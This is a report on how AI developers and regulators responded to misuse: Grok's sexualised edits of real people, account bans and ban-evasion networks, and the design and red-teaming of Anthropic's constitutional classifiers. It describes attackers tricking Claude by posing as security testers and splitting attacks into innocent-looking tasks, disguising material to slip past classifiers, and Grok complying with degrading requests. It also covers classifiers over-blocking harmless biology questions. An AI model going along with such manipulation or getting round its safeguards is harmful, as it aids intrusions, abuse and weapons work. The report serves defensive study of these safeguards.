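| 8 | X limited Grok's image creation on the network to paying users | Paying users could still edit photographs of real people |
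| 14 | X announced a block on editing real people into revealing clothing, for all users, and a regional block on generating such images where they are illegal | The restrictions did not extend to Grok's separate app and website |

Bloomberg's *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal* (2026) reported the French complaint six days before X restricted anything, and NDTV Profit's *'No Place In Europe'* reported the Commission's complaint. If Grok posted images at an even rate over the nine days, it posted nearly three million in those six days, including about 1.2 million sexualised images of women by the lower estimate. X could probably have limited the feature to subscribers on the first day, because doing so required no new training.

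The paywall significantly reduced the number of images, according to Conger and colleagues. It capped the number of users, and DW reports that it was meant to stop anonymous people from abusing the tool, since payment makes a user easier to trace. But each remaining user could do as much harm as before. A daily limit on edits per account was another option, though it is impossible to say how much it would have prevented because the published counts don't show how many images each person made.

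X's announcement of 14 January (date from MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *xAI Moves to Rein in Grok After Backlash Over Explicit Images*) went further by barring the harmful use for subscribers too. The next day The Washington Times (2026) noted reports that the block was not yet working, and TechSpot cited reports that people could easily get around it. By 22 January, Conger and colleagues found, Grok's public account largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, because the rule was written around particular garments.

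Reuters ran the most systematic test, reported in The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don't consent*. Nine reporters in the United States and Britain gave Grok clothed photographs of themselves and each other and asked it to put them in sexualised or humiliating poses. Between 14 and 16 January, it complied with 45 of 55 requests. In 31 of those cases the reporters had warned that the person was especially vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the image to degrade the person. On 27 and 28 January, it complied with 29 of 43 requests.

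The success rate fell from 82% to 67%, but with samples this small the difference could be chance. Reuters could not tell whether X or xAI had changed anything. The first batch began on the day of the announcement, so X may not have finished applying the block, but that can't explain the results of the second batch, two weeks later. The reporters did not ask for nudity or explicit acts, so the test doesn't show whether Grok would have produced those.

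ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama refused identical or nearly identical prompts, which shows that other companies had already found ways to block such requests while still offering their chatbots. xAI could therefore restrict the feature without withdrawing the whole product.

X's measures worked much better on public images than on private ones. Reuters confirmed that the public account was no longer producing the same flood of images, and experts had told Conger and colleagues that the flood's scale and public nature set the episode apart. Someone could still privately make a degrading picture of a colleague and share it. Images already posted also had to be removed separately. The Center for Countering Digital Hate found that 29% of the sexualised images of children in its sample were still accessible on 15 January, and Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized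 images* reports that images from deleted posts remained available at their direct web addresses.

### How regulators responded to Grok

The Philippines and Malaysia, which had blocked Grok, lifted their blocks after X's announcement. Ofcom welcomed the changes but continued the investigation it had opened in January. California's attorney general sent X and xAI a letter on 16 January ordering them to stop generating nonconsensual explicit images, and 35 state attorneys general wrote to xAI to ask how it would prevent them.

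The European Commission, however, considered the new measures insufficient and opened a formal investigation of X on 26 January. El Español's *Bruselas lanza otro expediente sancionador contra X por las imágenes sexualizadas* (2026) quotes a spokesman who argued that limiting the images was not enough and that X had to eliminate them completely. The maximum fine is 6% of the company's turnover. Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026) reports that the Commission is also examining whether X should have submitted a special risk assessment before it added Grok's features to the network. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok.

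The formal investigations have moved far more slowly than the restrictions. In October, Ofcom had finished gathering evidence but had not decided whether X had broken the law, and on 3 December Vergnolle still described the Commission's outcome as pending. Informal pressure produced quicker changes. British law did not let Ofcom investigate the creation of illegal images in the separate Grok app, but Ofcom reports that xAI restricted images of real people in revealing clothing there after discussions in January. It is unclear when the restriction took effect, because Conger and colleagues found that the app and website still allowed private sexual content on 22 January, and Reuters' reporters still got sexualised images of real people from Grok a week later.

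In early December, an EU ban took effect on AI tools that make sexually explicit images of identifiable people without their consent. Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect* reports that the Commission also asked Apple, Google and Meta how they protect users from such tools, which brings in the app stores. The ban gives a developer less room to restrict a feature only partly, but its reach may depend heavily on how courts read "explicit". Many of the images that Reuters obtained showed people in bikinis, and it isn't clear that a court would count those as explicit.

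## Suspending accounts and blocking groups of users

Capping or switching off a feature affects everyone who uses it. Banning the right account affects the person or organisation that misused the model but does very little harm to legitimate users. The server can enforce a ban within minutes of the decision, but finding the account takes much longer, and a determined user may soon return under another name.

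### From a flagged conversation to a ban

According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which concerns violence, automated systems first scan what users write and do. These systems include classifiers, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. A trained reviewer then reads each flagged conversation in context and looks at the account's behaviour over time. The reviewer may dismiss the flag, pass the case on for closer review or find a violation. Human review matters because a novelist and someone planning an attack may write similar things.

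If the violation warrants a ban, OpenAI aims to revoke access immediately. It may also close the user's other accounts and try to stop the user from opening new ones. The user can appeal. Staff investigate the most serious cases further, and the company notifies the police when a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk to other people. Reviewers can refer a case even if the user has not mentioned a target, a method and a date.

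Investigators look for a user's other accounts by checking what accounts have in common. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives examples from three campaigns to copy the company's models. Some accounts shared payment methods and sent similar prompts at coordinated times. Investigators also compared internet addresses and request metadata, the technical information that accompanies a prompt. In one campaign, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff at a rival company.

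Each of these signals can mislead. Colleagues in one office may share an internet address, and thousands of strangers can use the same commercial VPN, a service that hides a user's address by routing the connection through its own machines. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes two surveillance operations that used the same VPN exit point and that investigators linked to local security bodies in China. The shared exit point was a useful lead, but banning everyone who used such a point would cut off many unrelated people.

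An account can also deserve a ban even if its individual requests look harmless. Anthropic banned a buyer who used Claude to obtain goods for Russian government and defence customers. The requests for quotes and suppliers were routine, but the buyer's briefings to a director openly described the work as a way around European trade controls.

### Warnings and temporary suspensions

Developers do not close every account at the first violation. On its help pages, OpenAI distinguishes a warning, which leaves access unchanged, from a temporary suspension and a permanent closure. Users can ask for a review of any of these actions.

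In November 2026 OpenAI introduced escalating penalties for people who try to obtain child sexual abuse material (CSAM) from ChatGPT. *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* (Kumari) reports that ChatGPT removes the flagged conversation and pauses the user's access for 24 hours. A warning explains the harm and directs the user to specialist services that help people stop. Repeated violations can lead to a longer restriction, closure of the account and a report to the police. *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (Indian Express, 2026) also reports that the first suspension lasts 24 hours.

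According to Business Today's *ChatGPT can suspend accounts over CSAM requests*, OpenAI's help pages provide for suspension only in some cases and set no standard length. OpenAI emails the user the reason and duration, and an appeal does not automatically restore access. A longer suspension or closure follows a separate review.

Suspending an account for one day does little to reduce the user's access. It may stop someone who would give up when confronted, and a harmless user flagged by mistake loses a day of access instead of the account. It would be a poor response to an organised attacker, who would learn that the developer had noticed and could resume the next day.

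Business Today reports that the penalties apply to personal accounts on the web and mobile apps but not to voice mode, the desktop apps, the coding tool Codex, or business and education workspaces. Someone who uses ChatGPT without signing in may see the warning but has no account to suspend. OpenAI's general ban on such requests still applies to all of these users.

A developer can decide what to do about a flag faster when its reviewers have less to look at. OpenAI reports that in early tests its new image classifier sent 48% fewer images for review than the existing system and found roughly the same number of abusive ones, so reviewers could reach the real cases sooner. OpenAI also offers the classifier to vetted organisations.

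### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its coding tool, Claude Code, to break into other organisations' networks. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsors the group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the company spent the next ten days working out the extent of the operation, banning accounts as it identified them and notifying affected organisations. The group had targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

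The attackers had persuaded Claude to help by claiming to work for security firms that were testing defences. They also divided each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own. Only the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Anthropic does not say when the campaign began, so it is unclear how long the attackers worked undisturbed.

Ten days is reasonably fast for an investigation but slow compared with the attacks. In the examples Anthropic describes, Claude took one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness and two to six hours to copy and sort a database, while a person spent only minutes approving the steps. At that pace, the group could go from a first scan to stolen data in three to ten hours. The group took user credentials and other sensitive data, and Anthropic found evidence that it had handed lasting access to other teams. Bans could not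 recover the data or close that access, so the victims had to secure their own networks.

Banning accounts one at a time stops each one sooner but also warns the group. If investigators wait until they have found all of its accounts, they can close them together, but the attacks continue in the meantime. Anthropic was probably right to ban accounts as it found them, because the group was breaking into real networks.

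Anthropic describes data thefts in 2026 by suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment not to publish it. In one, the attackers went from first access to bulk theft within hours. In another, they used a single stolen developer token to take full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A review team that works through a queue of flags will rarely stop attacks this fast, so stopping them depends mostly on the checks that run during each request.

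For roughly three weeks, one of these attackers used an API key stolen from a victim to attack other organisations. Requests made with a stolen key appear to come from the legitimate customer. Blocking the key stops the attacker, but it also stops the customer's own software until the customer installs a new key.

### Why banned users come back

In May 2026 Anthropic's biological safety classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for a project to alter the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus in ways that could make it more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Investigators connected the request to a platform that served dozens of life-science researchers, some with links to military institutions, in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models. Anthropic banned the associated accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and informed other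 AI companies and governments.

The operator regained access within days, and within weeks it was developing the platform through consumer subscriptions under new identities. It also programmed the platform to send biology prompts to other companies' more permissive models. Claude wrote much of that code after the operator presented the task as a way to reduce unnecessary refusals. The platform's customers continued to reach Claude through partners with zero data retention.

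The classifier had blocked every exchange connected with the original request, so it probably removed more risk than the bans did. But Claude later helped edit the project's research materials, which described the changes to the virus as a loss of function, so the classifier was not a complete barrier either. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm. It withholds the names of the institutions and countries, so outsiders cannot check how dangerous the work was.

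The longer a banned user takes to return, the more a ban reduces their access. If a developer takes D days on average to find and ban an account, and the user takes R days to open another, then over a long period the user has access for D / (D + R) of the time. The numbers below are invented.

| Days until the ban (D) | Days until the user returns (R) | Share of time with access |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | 87% |
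| 5 | 3 | 63% |
| 20 | 30 | 40% |
| 5 | 30 | 14% |

A user who can return in three days still has access most of the time, even if they are detected four times as fast. In this example, making a new account harder to open, perhaps with an identity check, reduces access more than faster detection does. A user who keeps spare accounts ready has an R close to zero and loses almost no access when banned.

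Some users turn to another provider or a less protected model instead of opening a new account. One researcher planning experiments on bird flu used only Anthropic's weakest models, because the classifiers on the stronger ones blocked such work. Anthropic estimates that those models gave mainly clerical help. The Chinese AI company Zhipu stopped trying to extract cyber capabilities from Fable and moved to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, whose safeguards its staff considered weaker. Developers can close some of these routes by warning one another. OpenAI has joined Lantern, a programme through which companies share signals about child sexual exploitation, and Anthropic passed on its findings about the biology platform.

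A ban also doesn't stop work that no longer needs the model. One subscriber, probably an independent consultant in Bamako, used Claude to build a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. The platform monitors about 25 million SIM cards, and the subscriber removed the warrant requirement from the part that writes a dossier on any phone number. Anthropic banned the account, which disrupted further design work, but the platform remained in operation because it runs on local machines with a local model.

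### Networks of fraudulent accounts

The largest ban-evasion operations that Anthropic has disclosed extracted answers in bulk to train other models, a practice called distillation. Developers routinely distil their own models, but they object when rivals collect the answers without permission, through accounts opened with false identities, stolen cards or stolen keys.

Many of them buy access from resellers that run what Anthropic calls "hydra clusters". These networks spread requests across Anthropic's API and several cloud platforms, and replace each banned account with a new one. One reseller managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests to make it harder to detect.

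In February 2026 Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges, sent through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese developers. It gave further figures in September.

| Company | Disclosed in February 2026 | Disclosed in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 exchanges | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million from May to July |
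| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure |
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million from May to July |
| Zhipu | Not accused | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |

The volumes attributed to DeepSeek and Moonshot rose sharply after the first disclosure. Better detection may explain part of the increase, but the figures don't show that enforcement had stopped either company. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its requests to a second pool.

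These are Anthropic's own attributions, and it competes with the companies it accuses. According to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*, the three companies named in February had not responded publicly by the time it was published. There is some support from OpenAI, which told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security.

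Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind suspicious accounts and act against all of its accounts, instead of banning each one separately. It can require proof of identity from accounts that show signs of resale, and it bans those that fail to provide it. Claude also shows users a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, which makes its answers less useful for training other models. This doesn't depend on finding the accounts, so it still works after someone copying the model moves to new ones.

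Resellers complicate bans because one account may serve many people. Anthropic found a reseller account that handled tens of thousands of messages from more than a dozen unrelated customers within days. In about an hour, one customer used it to draft a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. Reviewers who judge such an account by its overall behaviour could easily miss that customer, and banning the account would also cut off the others, whatever they were doing.

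### Blocks on countries and owners

A developer can also refuse to serve a whole country or every company with certain owners. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, citing national security.

A country block, like the regional blocks on single features, relies on internet addresses, so users can get around it by hiding their location. The biology platform sent its traffic through machines in the United States, and most of the 5,380 fraudulent accounts that Moonshot used appeared to be in Singapore and Japan.

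Blocking customers by ownership requires the developer to know who controls them. According to Anthropic, MiniMax resold access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models through a shell company it had set up, which did not disclose the connection, apparently to collect users' exchanges with the models for training. Checking company names would not have revealed the link to MiniMax.

These blocks also exclude many people who pose little danger. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to state institutions that it considers adversarial and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. These researchers had already got around the block, so the count leaves out scientists who obeyed it and went without the model. A developer that added a country to its list during an emergency would immediately cut off law-abiding users there, while organised groups could switch to a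 reseller.

Blocking a group of users gives the developer a clear reason to close an account when it cannot establish what the user intends. In May 2026 Anthropic banned researchers who had used Claude to study venoms and redesign toxins, work that could lead to medicines or to weapons. Its biological classifier had not blocked most of the work, because Anthropic had designed it to keep novices from making known weapons. Anthropic banned the researchers for violating its regional restrictions, so it did not have to decide whether the research was harmful. Someone doing the same work in a permitted country would not have broken that rule.

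### What reviewers can see

Under zero data retention, reviewers have no stored conversations to compare across accounts. Payment and account details may still link users, but if a partner company sells the access, it may hold those details.

The biology platform used a service with zero data retention to hide its customers' prompts. Its developers also worked through resellers and false accounts outside that service, which is probably how Anthropic learned so much about the operation. A more careful operator might have revealed only the requests that the classifier blocked.

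Some misuse can't be detected without such comparisons. A China-based studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps that it advertised as having only human users. In two weeks of April 2026, these personas talked to at least 25,000 people. The studio's instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play service, and no single exchange revealed how it made money or that it was deceiving users. Most of its accounts belonged to proxy networks, so Anthropic often catches accounts like these through its broader checks for account abuse.

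Anthropic considers some data retention necessary to offer strong biological capabilities safely. This disadvantages customers who choose zero retention for legitimate reasons, such as a hospital that does not want another company to store patients' details. A developer could limit the harm by requiring retention only for its riskiest capabilities.

### Mistaken bans

Anthropic publishes enforcement figures every six months on its Transparency Hub, including those for the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025) and the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). The campaign site No AI Lockout and the article *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately* relay the newest available figures, for the second half of 2025.

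| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Successful appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |

These percentages don't measure how often bans were mistaken, because in the latest period there was about one appeal for every 28 bans, and Anthropic itself decided the outcome. Many of the banned accounts with no appeal probably belonged to resellers or automated networks that had no grounds for one, but others may have belonged to people who didn't know how to appeal or didn't expect it to work. If 1% of the bans in that period were mistakes, 14,500 accounts wrongly lost access, more than eight times the number that Anthropic restored.

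Unverified reports from users suggest how mistaken bans could happen. In *Banned for "Child Sexual Exploitation" (False Positive)*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a user describes running a bot that removed abusive messages from a chat group. The bot's instructions listed the sexual content to delete, and the user suspects that a filter mistook the list for a violation. In another post, *Manual Review Request*, a user in South Korea who lost a paid account in July 2026 over an alleged child-safety violation attributes the flag to studying for a medical licensing exam. OpenAI says that discussing a sensitive topic does not by itself lead to permanent account closure.

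If the users are right, they lost their accounts and faced a serious accusation that they had limited means to answer. Suspending accounts temporarily, and closing them only after a person has reviewed the case, would reduce that harm. A real offender would gain little extra time, since the account stays locked during the review.

Banning whole organisations works better against networks of accounts, but mistakes do more harm. *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately* cites reports that an entire company can lose access to Claude at once. An employee who broke the rules, or a thief with a stolen key, could then stop the work of staff who had done nothing wrong.

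## Adding or retraining classifiers on a live model

A classifier scores requests and answers as they pass through the server, so it can stop a harmful exchange on an account that nobody has flagged, including a new one, whereas a ban stops one account after someone has noticed the misuse. But a classifier's mistakes affect all users, so most of the work of building one goes into separating dangerous requests from harmless ones that resemble them.

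### Writing the rules and generating examples

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's method, which begins with a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language about what the classifier should block and what it should allow. In the paper's example on chemical weapons, the blocked list covers acquiring, purifying and scaling up the production of restricted chemicals, and the permitted list covers school chemistry, household products and common medicines. Staff also put harmful subjects outside chemistry, such as counterfeiting money, on the permitted list so that the classifier doesn't flag problems that other safeguards handle. The permitted list is essential for limiting false positives, because a classifier trained only on forbidden chemistry might treat all chemistry as suspicious.

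A language model without refusal training then writes requests and answers for every category on both lists. Staff filter out any in which the model refused or strayed from the subject. They expand the rest by having software translate and rephrase them and combine them with known jailbreaks, and they prompt a model to invent more attacks. Poor examples of attacks may make the classifier worse, so Sharma and colleagues recommend checking that each generated attack works on an unprotected model. They got additional harmless examples from outside contractors instead of customers' conversations, so a developer could build a classifier this way even if its customers had zero data retention.

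A small language model then learns from the examples to tell the two lists apart. The classifier for requests reads the whole request before the main model answers. The classifier for answers has a harder job, because users see an answer as the model writes it. After each token (a word or part of a word), it scores how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, based on the text so far. If the score passes a threshold, the server cuts the answer off. Sharma and colleagues found that in 1.17% of jailbreak attempts, the part the user had already seen by then was harmful.

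### The threshold and the safety margin

Lowering a classifier's threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on how much the classifiers could raise the refusal rate on harmless traffic. The limits were half a percentage point on longer conversations from WildChat, an open collection of people's chats with ChatGPT, and five points on harmless prompts that sound harmful.

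A developer that fears a catastrophe may set the threshold much lower and accept a wide safety margin. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 into harmless ones, ambiguous ones such as finding a vulnerability, and plainly harmful ones such as building a chain of exploits. At launch the classifiers blocked the last two groups and, as a safety margin, some probably harmless requests. Anthropic made this margin much wider than in any earlier release.

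The margin gives some protection against jailbreaks as well as ordinary mistakes. A jailbreak that shifts the classifier's judgement only a little unlocks requests just inside the boundary. If the margin is wide, those requests are harmless, and an attacker has to shift the judgement much further to reach anything dangerous. How wide the margin needs to be depends on what the model could do if the classifier failed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the successor released in September, explains that the company chose a wider margin because the new model was better at cyberattacks.

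A classifier's safety margin affects some legitimate users far more than others. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked so that everyone else could use the model while staff refined the classifier. seconds0, a website that names no author, tried 120 harmless multiple-choice exam questions on it. Fable 5 blocked 43, including all 15 in high-school biology and 11 of 15 in virology, but none in mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. The older Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The sample is small and the source obscure, though the pattern fits Anthropic's description. An average block rate would hide these differences between subjects.

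### When harmful requests are rare

If harmful requests are rare enough, even an accurate classifier will block more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose one request in 100,000 is harmful, and a classifier blocks 99% of harmful requests and 0.5% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it would block nearly all of the 10 harmful ones and about 5,000 harmless ones, so only about one blocked request in 500 would be harmful.

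The proportion changes a great deal with the assumptions. All the figures below are invented, and each row describes a million requests.

| Harmful requests | Share of harmful caught | Share of harmless blocked | Harmful stopped | Harmless blocked | Harmful among those blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 0.5% | 9.9 | 5,000 | 1 in 500 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 0.05% | 9.9 | 500 | 1 in 50 |
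| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 0.05% | 9 | 500 | 1 in 57 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 0.5% | 990 | 4,995 | 1 in 6 |

Moving the threshold from the first row's setting to the third's unblocks 4,500 harmless requests and lets through about one more harmful one. The stricter setting is worth keeping only if that harmful request would do more damage than blocking the 4,500 harmless ones. Most people would accept blocking that many to stop one request for help with a biological weapon, but not to stop one for an insulting poem. This is a good reason for a developer to set different thresholds for different dangers.

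The example also shows why a classifier's flag is poor grounds for a ban. If the developer in the first row closed an account after every flag, nearly all the closures would be mistakes. A flag can reasonably lead to a blocked answer, which is a minor inconvenience to a harmless user, or to a human review, although 5,000 flags per million requests would soon overwhelm reviewers. In the last row, a larger share of flags are correct because harmful requests are a hundred times as common. A developer might get closer to that share by applying a strict classifier only to accounts or subjects where misuse is concentrated.

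### Running it silently, then switching it on

Before a new classifier blocks any requests, the developer can run it on live traffic without affecting users and record what it would have blocked. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test of Anthropic's newer design on requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The classifier flagged 0.05% of those requests.

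A silent run measures how much a classifier would hinder legitimate users much better than a public test set can, because the developer's customers may make quite different requests from those in the test set. It doesn't measure how many attacks the classifier will stop, because nobody knows how many harmful requests the traffic contained, and attackers have no reason to change their methods while nothing is blocking them.

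A developer that has just confirmed a serious jailbreak can't spend a month testing a new classifier. It can instead run the classifier on a sample of stored conversations, as Sharma and colleagues did with 5,000 from Anthropic's chat service. Their classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. That is only 19 conversations, so chance could easily have moved the figure by half in either direction. A sample of that size would reveal a classifier that refuses far too often, but wouldn't distinguish a good one from a mediocre one. Customers with zero data retention leave no stored conversations to sample, so the developer learns least about how the classifier affects them.

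The software around the classifier also needs testing. During Anthropic's first public contest, the classifier correctly flagged the model's answers to one tester, but a bug in the server software let up to 128 more tokens, about a paragraph, through after each flag. This made it look as if the tester had found a universal jailbreak.

### Refusal or fallback

Before switching the classifier on, the developer has to decide whether to refuse flagged requests or fall back to another model. Anthropic chose fallback for Fable 5, initially sending flagged requests to Opus 4.8 and later to Opus 5. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the company's argument that an answer from Opus is "a far better experience than an outright refusal", and its early figure that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback. If nearly 5% of sessions did, most of the affected users were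 probably harmless, since serious misuse is rare. Fallback made such broad flagging tolerable because most of the people affected still got a useful answer.

Sending flagged requests to a weaker model works only if that model lacks the dangerous ability. Anthropic reports that Fable 5, with its classifiers and this fallback in place, performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on tests of cyberattack skills, and far worse than the same underlying model without them. An attacker whose requests the classifier catches therefore gets what Opus 4.8 would have given him anyway. A developer would have to refuse flagged requests instead if its weaker models were also dangerous or if it had none in service.

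The developer also has to decide whether to tell users when a restriction affects their requests. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic at first hid a restriction on Fable 5 requests about developing advanced language models, which it expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic later made the restriction visible and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". A notice helps attackers by showing them at once which attempts have failed. Without one, though, harmless users cannot tell why the answers have become worse and have no reason to report false positives, so the developer loses its best source of corrections.

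OpenAI took a similar approach to cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as having High cyber capability under its Preparedness Framework. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, automated classifiers look for signs of suspicious activity and send high-risk traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2. The logs show which model answered, and users of the coding tool see a notice and can report a mistake with a command.

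At first, OpenAI applied these checks to whole accounts. Someone whose work looked suspicious lost access to GPT-5.3-Codex until they joined a trusted-access programme, which requires identity verification. OpenAI planned to check individual requests instead in most cases, a change supported by how quickly wrong flags add up. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless requests at random, a programmer who sends 100 requests has a 39% chance of being flagged at least once. At 0.05%, the chance is still about 5%. OpenAI expected its measures to affect a very small portion of traffic, and it may well look for a pattern instead of a single flag, but any rule that restricts a whole account after a few wrong flags will affect the heaviest users first.

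Checking accounts does make it harder for an attacker to retry. If only a single request falls back, the attacker can rephrase it and try again, perhaps fourteen times in an hour, but if the account falls back, the attacker needs a new one. A developer could combine the two by letting individual requests fall back at once and restricting an account only after repeated flags on clearly harmful requests, well outside the safety margin.

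### Why this is quicker than retraining the model

A classifier is separate from the model, so adding one doesn't change the model's weights. The model's abilities therefore cannot get worse, and staff don't have to repeat the tests that a changed model would need. If the classifier works badly, staff can switch it off to return the service to its earlier state.

Classifiers are also small. Anthropic trained several from Haiku, the smallest of its main models, and one from an internal model about a third of that size. When a new danger appears, staff edit the rules and generate new examples instead of collecting them by hand. Sharma and colleagues adapted their classifiers this way whenever they noticed a weakness during development. They had also tried training the main model to refuse attacks that had succeeded, but what it learned on ordinary text did not reliably carry over to other kinds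 of text, such as computer code.

Retraining a classifier can still take weeks. Anthropic spent several weeks making Fable 5's biology classifier more precise, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The company rewrote the rules, consulted internal and outside experts, generated new data, retrained the classifier and checked the result. Computing was probably a minor part of that time. Deciding where a medical question ends and a weapons question begins takes people who know the subject, and they disagree. A developer in a hurry can block the whole subject first and draw the finer line later, as Anthropic did with biology before it cut fallbacks by about 85% in August.

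The other cost is running the classifier on every request for as long as the model is in use, whereas retraining the model is a one-time expense. Most of Anthropic's classifier engineering since 2025 has gone into reducing this running cost.

### Anthropic's classifiers from 2025 to 2026

The first version of the classifiers resisted attack but was unusable. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack it, about 183 of whom were active, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that drew out answers to ten questions about weapons of mass destruction. The testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and none of their 113 reports obtained all ten answers with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. But the classifiers were as large as the model they guarded and refused about 44% of ordinary traffic.

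For the second version, the team used smaller classifiers, expanded the list of permitted subjects and reset the thresholds. In automated tests on chemical weapons, the jailbreak success rate fell from 86% to 4.4%, while refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points and computing by 23.7%. The same method refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic when the team applied it to the contest's broader rules, so the breadth of the rules affects false positives at least as much as the quality of the classifier.

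Sharma and colleagues also estimated how classifiers could affect a long project, modeling the attacker on their best tester. They assume that an unprotected model gives someone a 95% chance of completing each step. With classifiers, the attacker gets a full answer 60% of the time and otherwise a partial one, which gives a 50% chance of completing the step. The average chance per step is then 77%, and the chance of finishing 50 steps falls from about 8% to about two in a million. This is only an illustration, because it assumes that failures are independent and that the attacker gets one try at each step. An attacker who can repeat failed steps would do far better. Even so, the protection grows with the number of answers a project needs, as in the earlier example of an attack that needs ten.

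In later testing, some attackers got past Anthropic's separate request and answer classifiers by disguising harmful material so that neither the request nor the answer looked dangerous by itself. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. This worked better but used 50% more compute. They then added a first-stage classifier that needs little compute to screen every exchange and pass on only the suspicious ones. Because the first stage doesn't block anything itself, it can flag too many exchanges without annoying users.

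In the final design, the first stage is a linear probe, which reads the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. The probe calculates

p = σ(w · x + b)

where x is the set of activations at a given point in the answer, w and b are numbers that training adjusts, and σ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. The model has already computed x, so the probe costs almost nothing. In one example that Cunningham and colleagues give, it needs about 377,000 operations per token, against about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. About 5.5% of traffic goes on to the second stage, where the system adds 55% of the probe's score to 45% of the exchange classifier's. A text classifier and a probe tend to make different mistakes, more so than two text classifiers do, which reduces the chance that one trick will defeat both layers. The drawback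 is that a probe fits only the model whose activations it learned from, so each new model needs its own.

Testers tried to get useful answers to eight questions. The table lists an attack as a high-risk weakness if it succeeded on more than five of them.

| Design | High-risk weaknesses | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost (first row = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
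| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The best-supported result is the reduction in extra computing. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the system would need roughly 1% more computing if the company applied it to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic, down from 23.7% for the 2025 version.

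The gain in robustness is less certain because testers found so few weaknesses. If the final design were no better than the first, testers would have found at most one weakness in 198,000 attempts about 12% of the time. The guarded models, questions and rewards also differed between rounds. The last three designs differ by a handful of weaknesses, too few to rank them.

Anthropic's claim about refusals also needs correcting. The company describes the 0.05% rate as an 87% drop from the original system, using the 0.38% rate from the 2025 paper as the baseline. Cunningham and colleagues found that their own version of the older design refused 0.073% of ordinary traffic, which makes the drop about a third. Two of the intermediate designs also refused less than the final one.

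A contest in which nobody finds a universal jailbreak is also limited evidence that none exists. Nobody in the reward programme found one for the two-stage design that produced answers as detailed as an unprotected model's, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Anthropic also acknowledges that one of its contests against the first generation produced a universal jailbreak. The 2025 paper reports none, so Anthropic presumably means a later contest. Two of the attacks on the older classifiers cut a model's score on graduate-level science questions from 74% to 49% and 32%, so the answers attackers obtain may be much worse than the model could give.

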